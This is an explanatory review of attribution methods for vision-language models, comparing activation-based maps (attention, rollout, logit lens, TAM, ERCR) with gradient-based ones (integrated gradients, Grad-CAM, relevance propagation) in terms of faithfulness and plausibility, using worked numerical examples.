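# Activation-based and gradient-based attribution in vision-language models: which better identifies the image evidence a model uses

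## What does it mean for a model to use part of an image?

A vision-language model (also abbreviated VLM, LVLM or MLLM) is a neural network that takes an image and a text as input and produces either more text, such as the answer to a question about the image, or a score for how well the two match. People who act on such an answer, like a radiologist reading a generated report (*AnswerMap*, 2026), often want to know which part of the image it came from. Attribution methods try to show this with an attribution map, which scores each region of the image by how much it contributed to a chosen output. A heatmap laid over the image usually displays the scores.

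Many attribution maps come from activation-based or gradient-based methods. Activation-based methods use numbers that the model computes while producing its answer. Gradient-based methods work backwards from the answer to measure how sensitive it is to each part of the input. Comparing the two requires a standard for what counts as contributing to the answer, which depends on how the model turns an image into an answer.

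### From photograph to answer

A user gives a model a photograph of a street with a fire hydrant on the pavement and asks, "Is there a fire hydrant in the image?" The model answers "Yes". LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 used in much attribution research, produces this answer as follows.

The photograph enters at 336 by 336 pixels. An image encoder divides it into a grid of 24 by 24 patches, 576 in all (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026), and turns each patch into a vector, a long list of numbers. Inside the encoder, every patch can exchange information with every other. A small connecting network then converts the vectors to the size that the language model uses for words. In the first LLaVA (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023), this network was a single matrix W, so that H = W·Z, where Z is the encoder's output and H is the converted vectors. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*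 (2023) replaced the matrix with a two-layer network. Each converted vector is called an image token and stands for one patch of the image. The question becomes tokens too, roughly one per word or word fragment, and the language model receives the image tokens followed by the text tokens in one sequence.

The language model updates every vector in this sequence, layer by layer. In the notation of Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, slightly simplified, the update for position i at layer l is

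h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

where h is the hidden state, meaning the vector at that position, a is the contribution of attention and f that of a feed-forward network. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. It adds a weighted mixture of information from other positions, and some attribution methods read these attention weights directly.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the last position of the sequence by a matrix with one row for every word in its vocabulary. This gives each word a raw score, called a logit. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the most probable word becomes the answer. If "Yes" has a logit of 5, "No" has a logit of 3, and all other words score far lower, the probability of "Yes" is about 88%. A map for this answer has to explain the logit of "Yes" at the last position.

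Each position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused* that the question therefore cannot affect the image tokens, which come first. Their hidden states are the same whatever the question is, so the model must single out the relevant object at later positions. Zhang and colleagues traced how image information reaches the answer in several LLaVA models by blocking attention between groups of positions and recording how the probability of the answer changed. General information about the whole image reached the question tokens in the lower layers, information about the relevant objects followed in the middle layers, and the last position drew on the combined result in higher layers. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, found that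 the last position also takes some object information directly from the image tokens in the middle to late layers. A map of attention from the last position to the image therefore misses the information that arrives through the question tokens.

Newer models add routes for image information to reach the language model. Qwen3-VL accepts images at their original resolution, so the number of image tokens varies, and it compresses each 2 by 2 block of encoder vectors into one token. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), it also feeds image features from several encoder layers into deeper layers of the language model through a mechanism called DeepStack.

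CLIP-style encoders, by contrast, contain no text generator. As Neo and colleagues summarise, CLIP's training adjusts an image encoder and a text encoder together until matching images and captions get similar vectors. CLIP then outputs a score for how well the whole photograph matches a text such as "a photo of a fire hydrant". An attribution map for CLIP explains that score rather than a word's logit. LLaVA-1.5 uses CLIP's image encoder but passes the vectors of the separate patches to its language model.

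### Evidence, faithfulness and plausibility

Image evidence is causally used if changing it, with all else held fixed, changes the model's output. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, recoloured two objects in each of 64 photographs from red to blue, one at a time, giving 128 edits. For each edit, they asked the model the colour of the changed object and, as a control, of the unchanged one. In two sizes of Qwen3-VL, 65–74% of answers about the changed object turned to blue when the edit entered only at the language model's input, and none did when it entered only at the deeper layers. At most four control answers changed in any condition. The original DeepStack model showed the reverse pattern, with 63% of answers turning to blue when the edit entered at the deeper layers and 5% when it entered at the input. A map that covers only the input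 tokens would therefore miss most of the colour evidence that the original DeepStack model uses.

Such a result applies only to the change tested. If recolouring a bus changes the answer to a colour question, the model used the bus's colour for that answer, but the test doesn't show what it used to recognise the bus. A region is necessary if removing it destroys the output, and sufficient if showing it alone restores the output. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines a score for each. For a one-word answer and a set of regions S, the sufficiency score is p(answer | only S) and the necessity score is 1 − p(answer | everything except S). If the photograph contains two hydrants and the answer stays "Yes" when either one is hidden, neither is necessary, although each could be sufficient.

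Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. An attribution map is faithful to the extent that it shows the evidence the model causally used, and plausible to the extent that it matches what people would mark as relevant. A map can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot settle whether an explanation is faithful, because someone who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. Human labels mark the evidence a model should use, but an attribution map must also explain wrong answers, for which the model may have used other evidence.

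When a model is asked whether an object is present, its answer can depend on the object's usual surroundings as well as the object itself. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe et al., 2025) measured this dependence. Llama-3.2 recognised a hydrant 96% of the time in street scenes and 83% of the time in unusual places such as a warehouse. In street scenes without a hydrant, it reported one seven times as often as in random hydrant-free images. The researchers also removed the tokens covering various target objects before the image encoder processed them, then asked again whether the object was present. On everyday photographs from the COCO dataset, Qwen2-VL still answered "yes" 35.3% of the time when the typical surroundings were present and 15.1% when they were absent. Images with missing tokens are unlike the training data, which may inflate both figures but does not easily explain the gap between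 them. Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model from February 2026, still shows the dependence, recognising 96.9% of COCO objects in typical surroundings and 86.4% outside them.

Suppose the street photograph is one of these cases. The model correctly answers "Yes" and still answers "Yes" when an editor removes the hydrant, but switches to "No" when the editor replaces the road and kerb. A map that highlights the hydrant is then plausible but unfaithful. A reviewer judging by eye would probably reject the faithful map, which highlights the road and kerb, because it looks implausible. Finding out whether a particular photograph is such a case requires testing that photograph, because the percentages cannot show it.

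Sometimes the evidence a model uses is not in the image. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that diagnoses pneumonia from a phrase in the clinical notes while a heatmap highlights the lungs on the X-ray. A faithful heatmap of that X-ray would be nearly flat.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, and they argue for judging faithfulness by degree. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives one such definition, relative to a set of interventions and a tolerance. The attribution scores must predict the effects of those interventions within the tolerance, and the model's training must have prepared it for the altered states they create. The second condition probably isn't met when tokens are removed from a photograph, which is a reason for caution with the SpurLens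 figures.

### Activation-based and gradient-based methods

A forward pass is the ordinary computation from image and question to answer. An activation-based method computes its map using only quantities from the forward pass, such as attention weights or hidden states. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, the Token Activation Map (TAM). TAM multiplies the hidden state at each image position by the output weights of the answer word, keeps the positive results, then filters out interference and noise.

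A gradient-based method needs a backward pass, which starts from the chosen logit and computes how much it would change for a very small change in each number inside the network. Examples include Grad-CAM, which weights activations by their gradients, and methods that multiply attention weights by gradients.

Sources disagree about how to classify relevance propagation, which sends the answer's score back through the layers and divides it among the inputs. Li and colleagues list its basic form with attention-based methods, while *AnswerMap* groups relevance maps with gradients. Relevance propagation is gradient-based by the definition above because it needs a backward pass from the output.

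The two procedures can still produce the same map. A logit is a hidden state multiplied by fixed weights, so its gradient with respect to that hidden state is those weights. Li and colleagues therefore treat Grad-CAM in their experiments as equivalent to CAM, an older method that needs no backward pass.

Reading an activation can show that information is present at some point in the model, while changing the activation tests whether the output depends on it. The logit lens, a reading tool, multiplies a hidden state from a middle layer by the output matrix, as if that state were the final one, to see which words score highest. Veikherman and colleagues trained a simple classifier on such readings and applied it to questions that models had answered wrongly, for example by calling a red traffic light green. They estimate that the image tokens contained the evidence for the right answer in 84.4%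 of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. Their lower bounds, which rest on an assumption about the classifier's reliability, are 77.5% and 61.0%. A map built from readings could therefore highlight the red lamp even when the model answers "green".

Neo and colleagues used the logit lens to find words for the depicted objects at the matching image positions. They then replaced an object's tokens and their immediate neighbours, about 33 tokens on average, with an average token. In LLaVA-1.5, this overturned 51% of correct yes-or-no answers about the object and removed it from 72% of the descriptions that had mentioned it. Replacing only the object's own tokens, about 13 of them, reduced these figures to 15% and 33%, which suggests that information about an object spreads to the tokens around it. The study kept only images where masking the object with noise made the model miss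 it, so the sample deliberately excludes cases where the model could infer the object from the background. Activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another, is a more controlled intervention of this kind.

### Scores for comparing maps

A deletion test removes image regions from the highest ranked to the lowest on the map and plots the probability of the original answer. If the probability of "Yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 as the test removes successive quarters of the image, the area under the curve is 0.30. A lower area is better. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores regions in the same order. A rise from 0.1 to 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 would give an area of about 0.73, and a higher area is better. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) tested Grad-CAM on a hand-sign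 classifier. The deletion area was 0.081, compared with 0.211 for a random order, and the insertion area was 0.888, compared with 0.605.

Text generation complicates both tests, because a model may write a different sentence when part of the image is missing. For this reason, Li and colleagues consider such tests invalid for models that generate text. Fixed-response scoring avoids the problem by measuring the probability the model assigns to its original answer when shown the changed image. Chen and colleagues use this method, as does *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025). *AnswerMap* instead greys out the 8 highest-scoring cells of an 8 by 8 grid, asks the question again and counts how often a correct answer changes.

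Deletion and insertion test faithfulness. The remaining scores compare the map with a region that people have marked, so they measure plausibility. Suppose the hydrant covers 20 cells of the grid and the map highlights 30, of which 15 lie on the hydrant. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of shared cells by the number that either region covers, which gives 15 / 35, or 0.43. Precision is the share of highlighted cells that lie on the object, 15 / 30 or 0.50, and recall is the share of the object that the map highlights, 15 / 20 or 0.75. The pointing game uses only the highest-scoring point and counts a hit if it falls on the object, so 70 hits in 100 images give a score of 0.70. Li and colleagues noticed that larger models tend to encode an object in fewer tokens, which raised the precision of their maps but lowered the recall by more, and so reduced the IoU.

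## How do activation-based methods find image evidence?

Some activation-based methods read attention weights and others read hidden states, and each kind of reading can mislead in its own way.

### Attention maps and rollout

To make an attention map for LLaVA-1.5, a researcher takes the attention weights from the last position to the 576 image tokens in one layer and arranges them in a 24 by 24 grid. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute separate weights. The simplest maps average the weights over all heads, while some methods use only selected heads.

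Leaving out a final matrix, attention adds the following to position i:

a(i) = Σ α(i, j) · v(j), summed over the positions j that i can see

Here α(i, j) is the attention weight and v(j) is the value vector, which the model computes from the hidden state at position j. An attention map shows α but not v. Suppose the hydrant patch has a weight of 0.6 and a road patch has a weight of 0.1. If the hydrant's value vector would raise the logit of "Yes" by 0.1 at full weight and the road's by 3, the hydrant adds 0.06 and the road adds 0.3. The map then ranks the hydrant above the road, even though the road contributes more. Value vectors can also cancel, so two patches with weights of 0.3 that push the logit by +2 and −2 add nothing in total, yet both look bright on the map. Even a large contribution has no effect on the answer if later layers cancel it or don't use it.

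Attention weights also become harder to interpret after a few layers, because each position then holds a mixture of information from many others. Attention to the hydrant's position is no longer simply attention to the hydrant. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured this effect in a small six-layer text model they trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each input word in turn and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The rank correlation between attention weights and these changes averaged 0.69 in the first layer but was between −0.11 and 0.29 in the other five.

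Their remedy, attention rollout, follows attention back through the layers. For each layer, they average the attention matrix W over the heads and mix it with the identity matrix I:

A = 0.5·W + 0.5·I

The identity matrix stands for the part of each hidden state that passes to the next layer unchanged. Multiplying the matrices of all layers gives a weight for every pair of input token and final position, summed over all paths between them. For a vision-language model, this includes the paths through the question tokens, which a map of direct attention misses. Rollout raised the correlation at the sixth layer of the verb model from 0.29 to 0.71. The benefit was much smaller in DistilBERT, a larger text model that classified the sentiment of film reviews, where the final-layer correlation with gradients was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

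Rollout still leaves out the value vectors, so *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the hidden states evolve. Rollout also gives the same estimate regardless of which class scores highest, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes. One forward pass therefore yields the same map for "Yes" and "No".

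Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout only on models in which every position can attend to every other. They warned that in a text generator, where each position attends only to itself and earlier ones, rollout would favour early tokens. For example, suppose each of three positions divides its attention equally among the positions available to it. After one layer, rollout gives the first and second positions equal shares in the third, 0.17 each. After two layers, the first position's share is 0.32 and the second's is 0.24, regardless of what the tokens contain, because the second position has already drawn on the first. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of positions each one can attend to.

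*AtMan* (2023) introduced a method that manipulates attention and measures the effect on the output. It also reports a trial of rollout on a generative model with image input. Large artefacts appeared at the last two image patches, perhaps because each position could attend only to earlier ones. The rollout calculation would favour the opposite end of the image, so the distortion also depends on where a particular model concentrates its attention. On photographs with labelled objects, rollout reached a mean average precision of 43.6 and a mean average recall of 1.3, compared with 65.5 and 13.7 for AtMan.

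Attention maps can also be hard to obtain, because fast implementations such as FlashAttention do not return the attention weights. Li and colleagues had to rewrite their models' attention code to get them.

### The logit lens on image tokens

Hidden states contain the content that attention weights lack. A logit-lens map gives each image token i a score for one word:

score(i) = w · h(i)

where h(i) is the token's hidden state and w is the row of the output matrix for that word. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also applies a softmax over the whole vocabulary, which turns the scores at each patch into probabilities.

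Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers. The output weights are (2, −1) for "hydrant" and (−1, 2) for "road". Image token 1 shows the hydrant and has the hidden state (3, 1). Image token 2 shows the road and has the hidden state (1, 3). The score for "hydrant" is 2·3 − 1·1 = 5 at token 1 and 2·1 − 1·3 = −1 at token 2, so the map for "hydrant" highlights the hydrant. The score for "road" is −1 at token 1 and 5 at token 2, so the map for "road" highlights the road.

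If token 2 had the larger hidden state (8, 9), its score for "hydrant" would rise to 7, above the 5 at token 1, although its score for "road" would be 10. A map of raw scores would then highlight the road patch as evidence for "hydrant". If these were the only two words in the vocabulary, a map of probabilities would still correctly highlight token 1, where "hydrant" has a probability of over 99%, compared with about 5% at token 2.

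Veikherman and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing ranks. To test "red" as the colour of a traffic light, their tool, VELens, calculates the fraction of competing colour words that rank below "red" at each image token, regardless of where "red" ranks in the whole vocabulary. VELens then combines the results from all layers. On their test questions, this method separated correct from incorrect combinations of object and attribute with an area under the ROC curve of 0.95 for LLaVA-1.6-7B and 0.91 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

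The logit lens often returns unhelpful words. In the examples in *LatentLens* (2026), these include word fragments, punctuation and unrelated Chinese words, and a higher score does not reliably mean a better description. On images of printed text, the lens tends to return a plausible next word, because the output matrix is used to predict what comes next. At a patch showing the word "couch", for example, it returned "potato". LatentLens instead looks for the hidden states from written text that are most similar to the patch's, and it finds "couch".

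Maps that score each image patch for a word are also less informative when the model answers a yes-or-no question. A caption names the objects in the image, so a map for "hydrant" has an obvious meaning. When the answer is "Yes", the map shows how strongly each patch's hidden state favours the word "Yes". The question cannot affect the image tokens, so this map is the same whether the user asks about a hydrant, a road or a dog. A researcher could make a map for "hydrant" instead, but it would show where the model represents a hydrant, not why it answered "Yes".

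### The Token Activation Map

Li and colleagues designed TAM for models that write whole sentences. In one of their examples, Qwen2-VL-2B mentions a plate and later a fork, and the raw map for "fork" also highlights the plate. Li and colleagues found that words with closer links in the model's text representations had more similar maps. TAM tries to remove this overlap.

Suppose an image has two patches, the first showing the fork and the second the plate. The only words before "fork" are "plate" and "table".

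1. TAM computes a raw map A for "fork" with the logit lens and sets negative scores to zero. Suppose the result is (6, 4).
2. It makes a raw map for every preceding word in the prompt and the answer, then averages these maps into a weighted map E. Each word's weight is its relevance to "fork", which TAM obtains by applying the output weights of "fork" to the hidden state at that word's position. Earlier occurrences of "fork" itself get no weight. If "plate" has the map (0, 3) and relevance 3, and "table" has the map (2, 1) and relevance 1, then E = ¾·(0, 3) + ¼·(2, 1) = (0.5, 2.5).
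3. It finds the scale s that makes s·E as close as possible to A by least squares. The solution is s = (A·E) / (E·E) = 13 / 6.5 = 2.
4. It subtracts the scaled map, which gives (6, 4) − (1, 5) = (5, −1).
5. It smooths the result with a rank Gaussian filter and sets negative values to zero. Two patches are too few for the filter, so the final map here is (5, 0), which highlights only the fork.

The filter removes isolated bright spots. For each patch, it sorts the nine values in a 3 by 3 window and takes a weighted average, giving the median the most weight and other values less weight the further they rank from it. The weights spread more widely when the nine values vary more relative to their mean. If eight values are 1 and the ninth is 10, the filter returns about 1.05, provided the weights add up to one, while an ordinary average would return 2.

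Li and colleagues scored the maps on captions of COCO photographs. Obj-IoU is the IoU between an object word's map and the object's hand-drawn outline. Func-IoU is the share of the image that stays below a brightness threshold for words such as "the" and "and", which should have no image evidence. F1-IoU is the harmonic mean of the two. The table shows the results for Qwen2-VL-2B in percent, including those of ERCR, a later refinement.

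| Method | Obj-IoU | Func-IoU | F1-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw map | 21.2 | 51.9 | 30.1 |
| Raw map with subtraction only | 22.4 | 69.0 | 33.8 |
| Raw map with filter only | 24.8 | 43.3 | 31.6 |
| TAM | 27.4 | 68.4 | 39.1 |
| ERCR | 29.4 | 91.6 | 44.5 |

Subtraction alone mostly blanks the maps of function words and barely improves how well the maps locate objects. The type of filter matters little, since an ordinary Gaussian filter gives an F1-IoU of 38.2. All three scores measure plausibility, including Func-IoU, which assumes that a model never uses the image to choose a word like "the". TAM also beat the attention-based and gradient-based methods in the same study.

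Li and colleagues call steps 2 to 4 "estimated causal inference". The idea comes from the potential outcome model in statistics, which compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Here the two outcomes are the map for "fork" and the same map without the influence of the preceding words. The model never produces the second map, so TAM estimates that influence from the preceding words' maps.

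TAM does not intervene on the image, the text or the hidden states, and it needs no additional runs of the model. Li and colleagues regard this as an advantage because they consider interventions impractical for models that generate text. Steps 3 and 4 fit one map to another and keep the remainder, which shows what is distinctive about the map for "fork". This may differ from what caused the model to write "fork".

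As a causal check, Li and colleagues ran a placebo test in which they replaced the target word's map with that of a random earlier word. Obj-IoU fell to 6.2%, less than a quarter of its normal value. The drop confirms that TAM's maps are specific to the word. It does not show whether the model used the highlighted region, because the test changed only the map.

Subtraction can also remove relevant evidence from the map. In the caption "a red hydrant", the map for "red" probably covers the hydrant, so subtracting it weakens the map for "hydrant" where the hydrant is. Similarly, when a yes-or-no question contains the word "hydrant", TAM may subtract that word's map from the map for "Yes".

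### What ERCR repairs

ERCR, short for Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization, keeps TAM's general design and changes two parts of it.

The first change, evidence recomposition, addresses fragmented maps. Information about an object spreads over neighbouring image tokens, but the logit lens is applied to each token separately, so a map can show scattered patches where there is one object. Evidence recomposition runs the image through the model at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size and averages the three maps. The patch grid divides the object differently at each size, and averaging favours regions that score highly in all three maps.

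The second change is how ERCR measures the relevance of each preceding word. It compares the 50 words that the model ranks highest at that word's position with the 50 it ranks highest for the target. The more the two lists agree, especially near the top, the more weight the preceding word gets. ERCR then fits and subtracts the weighted map, as TAM does.

In tests on LLaVA, Qwen2-VL and InternVL models, ERCR had a higher F1-IoU than TAM for every model and dataset. On COCO captions with Qwen2-VL-2B, recomposition alone reached 36.7, the new subtraction alone reached 41.8, and the two together reached 44.5. ERCR took 1.93 seconds per image, and TAM took 1.61.

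Most of this gain comes from blanker maps for function words. With ERCR's Obj-IoU but TAM's Func-IoU, the combined score for Qwen2-VL-2B would be 41.1, 2 points above TAM instead of 5.4. For object words, the new subtraction removes 83% of the map's total score outside the object's outline, but also 58% of the score inside it. ERCR's developers acknowledge that the weighted map may contain useful evidence when a preceding word and the target refer to the same part of the image.

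### Final-layer image states cannot change the answer

TAM uses the last layer's hidden states, which enter the model's word classifier. At that layer, the hidden states at image positions have no effect on the answer. ERCR uses the same layer setting as the methods it builds on.

The final-layer states at the image positions do not affect the answer. In the final layer L, the last position gathers information from the states that the layer receives, h(j, L−1), because the layer is still producing the states h(j, L). No attention step comes after layer L, and the model computes the answer by multiplying the output matrix by the last position's state alone. Setting the final-layer states at all 576 image positions to zero would therefore leave every logit of the answer unchanged. Later words in the response would not change either, since their positions also attend only to the states that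 enter each layer.

CAM, the older method behind TAM's raw map, was better justified in the image classifiers it was designed for. Those classifiers averaged the features from all positions before scoring a class, so the class score was the average of the scores on the map. In a vision-language model, the scores at the image positions do not add up to the answer's logit. For the same reason, Li and colleagues' claim that Grad-CAM and CAM are equivalent holds only for the gradient of a word's score at an image position with respect to the state at that same position. The gradient of the actual answer's logit with respect to that state is zero.

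The argument is about hidden states, so the highlighted regions of the image may still have mattered. A defender of TAM can reply that each layer adds to a hidden state rather than replacing it, so the final state at the hydrant patch still contains much of what other positions took from that patch in earlier layers. A map of final states could then correlate well with the evidence the model used, even though those states don't affect the answer.

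ERCR's deletion tests support this reply. The tests removed the highest-ranked 30% of each image and used fixed-response scoring to measure the probability of the original object word. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the probability typically fell by a factor of about 7 with the raw maps, 9 with TAM and 11 with ERCR. In InternVL2.5-8B, the factors were 1.6, 7.6 and 9.7. Subtraction and filtering made the maps more faithful on this test, although neither step is causal. But the test covered only words that name a visible object, and the evidence for such words usually lies on the object itself, so any method that locates objects well should do well on it.

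The correlation is weaker where a model represents something without using it, as in the errors that Veikherman and colleagues studied. They also increased the model's attention to the region of the object in question, which corrected errors twice as often when their tool had found the right evidence in the image tokens as when it had not. In at least some of these cases, then, the evidence was readable before the intervention but affected the answer only afterward.

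The last layers may also be a poor place to look for image evidence. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) applied the logit lens to image tokens at layers 26 to 28 and mostly found commas, articles and prepositions. After the researchers removed a component common to text representations, the same patches gave words such as "bench" and "refrigerator". Earlier layers have an advantage because their states feed later attention. But Veikherman and colleagues found that the layer at which the evidence becomes readable varied with the model and the attribute. Even at an earlier layer, a high score for "hydrant" would not show that later positions used that information.

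## How do gradient-based methods find image evidence?

Unlike a logit-lens score, a gradient is zero for any hidden state that has no effect on the answer, even if that state clearly represents a hydrant. But a gradient measures only the response to a small change, so it may not accurately predict how the answer would change if the hydrant were removed.

### The plain gradient and input times gradient

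Let y be the output and x_i one number in the input, such as the brightness of a pixel. The plain gradient is

G_i = ∂y / ∂x_i

If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the logit of "Yes" by 0.002, the gradient of that logit with respect to the pixel is about 0.2. One backward pass computes the gradients for all pixels, and adding up their absolute values within each patch gives a map. Because the backward pass follows every route from the image to the answer, the map includes information that travels through the question tokens or enters deeper layers through DeepStack.

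The plain gradient measures sensitivity, not contribution. Input times gradient uses the product

x_i · ∂y / ∂x_i

In a linear model, where y = Σ w_i · x_i, the product of gradient and input is w_i · x_i, which is exactly what x_i adds to the output. A pixel with the value zero always scores zero. Depending on how the model scales its input, zero may mean black or an average colour, so the method implicitly compares the photograph with an image filled with that colour.

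### Saturation and integrated gradients

Suppose a model's output is the sigmoid σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), and removing the hydrant lowers x from 4 to 0. The output falls from 0.982 to 0.500, a change of 0.482. A linear estimate of this change multiplies the gradient by 4, the difference in x. At x = 4, where the curve is almost flat, the gradient is 0.0177 and the estimate is 0.071, about a seventh of the true change. At x = 0, the gradient is 0.25 and the estimate is 1.0, about double the true change. Attribution patching relies on the same kind of linear estimate.

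Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, averages the gradient along a path between a baseline image x′ and the actual image x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫ ∂y(x′ + t·(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dt, for t from 0 to 1

In the sigmoid example, the gradients at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 are 0.235, 0.149, 0.070 and 0.028. Each gradient covers a step of length 1, so their sum, about 0.48, approximates the true change. Finer steps give 0.482. For real networks, 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, according to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019).

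The match is no coincidence, because integrated gradients has a property called completeness:

Σ IG_i = y(x) − y(x′)

The scores of all pixels add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline.

The example proves that a gradient at one point can be a very poor estimate of the effect of a large change, but it does not prove that gradient maps of real models highlight the wrong regions. A sigmoid at the end of a network multiplies every pixel's gradient by the same factor, which makes the map fainter without changing the ranking of the pixels. Differentiating the logit instead of the probability removes this factor. Saturation inside the network is more serious because it can suppress the gradient for one region and not for another. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens in a particular vision-language model.

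The example also doesn't show that integrated gradients divides credit correctly, because it has a single input and completeness therefore allows only one score. When there are several inputs, completeness fixes only the total of their scores. Suppose a photograph contains two hydrants, a and b, each with the value 1 when visible and 0 when hidden. One model answers "Yes" if at least one hydrant is visible, and another answers "Yes" only if both are.

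| Model | Input times gradient (a, b) | Integrated gradients (a, b) | Change when one hydrant is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough: y = min(1, a + b) | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Both are needed: y = a·b | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |

Integrated gradients gives the same map for both models, although hiding one hydrant leaves the first model's output unchanged and reduces the second's to zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* acknowledges that the method does not address interactions between inputs.

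The result also depends on the path. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) defines integrated gradients for any curve between the two images. If the curve restores hydrant a before hydrant b, then a gets all the credit in the first model and b gets all of it in the second. Supporters of the straight path appeal to axioms. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) point out counterexamples to earlier proofs of uniqueness and offer new proofs. One shows that integrated gradients is the only method in a certain class that satisfies four axioms, including completeness and a rule that an input with no effect on the function scores zero. This is a good reason to prefer the straight path to an arbitrary one, but it is not evidence that the model processes the images along that path, such as a half-faded street, in its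 normal way.

### Grad-CAM

Pixel gradients produce detailed maps that often fail to separate one object from another. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, show a photograph of a dog and a cat for which Guided Backpropagation, a modified pixel gradient, gives nearly identical maps for either animal. Their own method works with the features in a late layer, where each position has many channels and each channel responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM gives channel k one weight, the average gradient over all Z positions, and uses these weights to combine the channels:

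α_k = (1/Z) · Σ ∂y / ∂A_k(i), summed over the positions i

map(i) = ReLU( Σ α_k · A_k(i) ), summed over the channels k

A_k(i) is the activation of channel k at position i, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. The weighted sum works like a logit-lens score, with α_k in place of the word's output weights.

The averaging reduces noise but assumes that a channel has much the same effect at every position. If a channel's gradient is +1 at the hydrant and −1 at the road, its average is zero and the channel contributes nothing to the map, even though the answer depends on it in both places. Selvaraju and colleagues designed the method for convolutional networks, in which a channel detects the same pattern at every position. They note that y can be any differentiable output, including a word in a caption or the answer to a question, which is how Grad-CAM came to be used on vision-language models.

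### Gradient-weighted attention

Gradients can also restore the value vectors v(j) that attention maps leave out. If g is the gradient of the output with respect to what attention adds to position i, the gradient with respect to the attention weight α(i, j) is g · v(j). Multiplying it by the weight gives

α(i, j) · (g · v(j))

The product of the attention weight and its gradient estimates how much position j contributes to the output through that attention head. In the earlier example, where the hydrant patch has a large weight and the road patch has a large effect, the products are 0.06 for the hydrant and 0.3 for the road, so gradient-weighted attention correctly ranks the road first.

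Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, turned this product into a map that spans all layers. For each layer, their method multiplies every head's attention matrix A by its gradient, sets negative entries to zero and averages the heads:

Ā = mean over heads of ( ∇A ⊙ A )⁺

It then updates a relevance matrix R, which starts as the identity matrix:

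R ← R + Ā · R

The product Ā · R accounts for what each position receives from other positions, including what those positions received in earlier layers. The method resembles attention rollout, but its gradients depend on the output, so "Yes" and "No" get different maps. Chefer and colleagues also give rules for models that process image and text in separate streams. LLaVA puts both in one sequence, so it needs only the rule above. The row of R for the last position then gives a score for each image token.

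Dropping the negative entries means that when the effects of two patches cancel, the map shows only the patch that raises the logit. R also tracks information only through the language model's attention layers, so the map shows which image tokens mattered but not which pixels produced them.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) uses a closely related product in Grad-ELLM, a method for text generators. Grad-ELLM multiplies the gradient at the last position's attention output by each earlier position's value vector and a token weight. Attention weights often concentrate on a few tokens, so the method replaces them with rescaled similarity scores that spread more evenly. This makes the map smoother, but its scores no longer estimate the contributions the model actually added.

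### Relevance propagation and AttnLRP

In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the contributions in each layer should add up to the logit (*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, 2025). If a neuron has a relevance of 2, and its value of 4 consists of 3 from one input and 1 from another, LRP divides the relevance in the same proportion, giving the inputs 1.5 and 0.5. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) expresses the result as input times a modified gradient, R = x ⊙ ∇̃y, where ∇̃ stands for a backward pass with altered rules at the nonlinear steps. One backward pass is therefore enough to compute the relevance of every input.

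Relevance is hard to divide in an attention layer because the layer multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, the attention weights and the value vectors. AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) sends relevance through both and approximates the softmax with a Taylor expansion. The older CP-LRP treats the attention weights as fixed and sends all relevance through the value vectors. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) attributes this value-only rule to AttnLRP, apparently by mistake.

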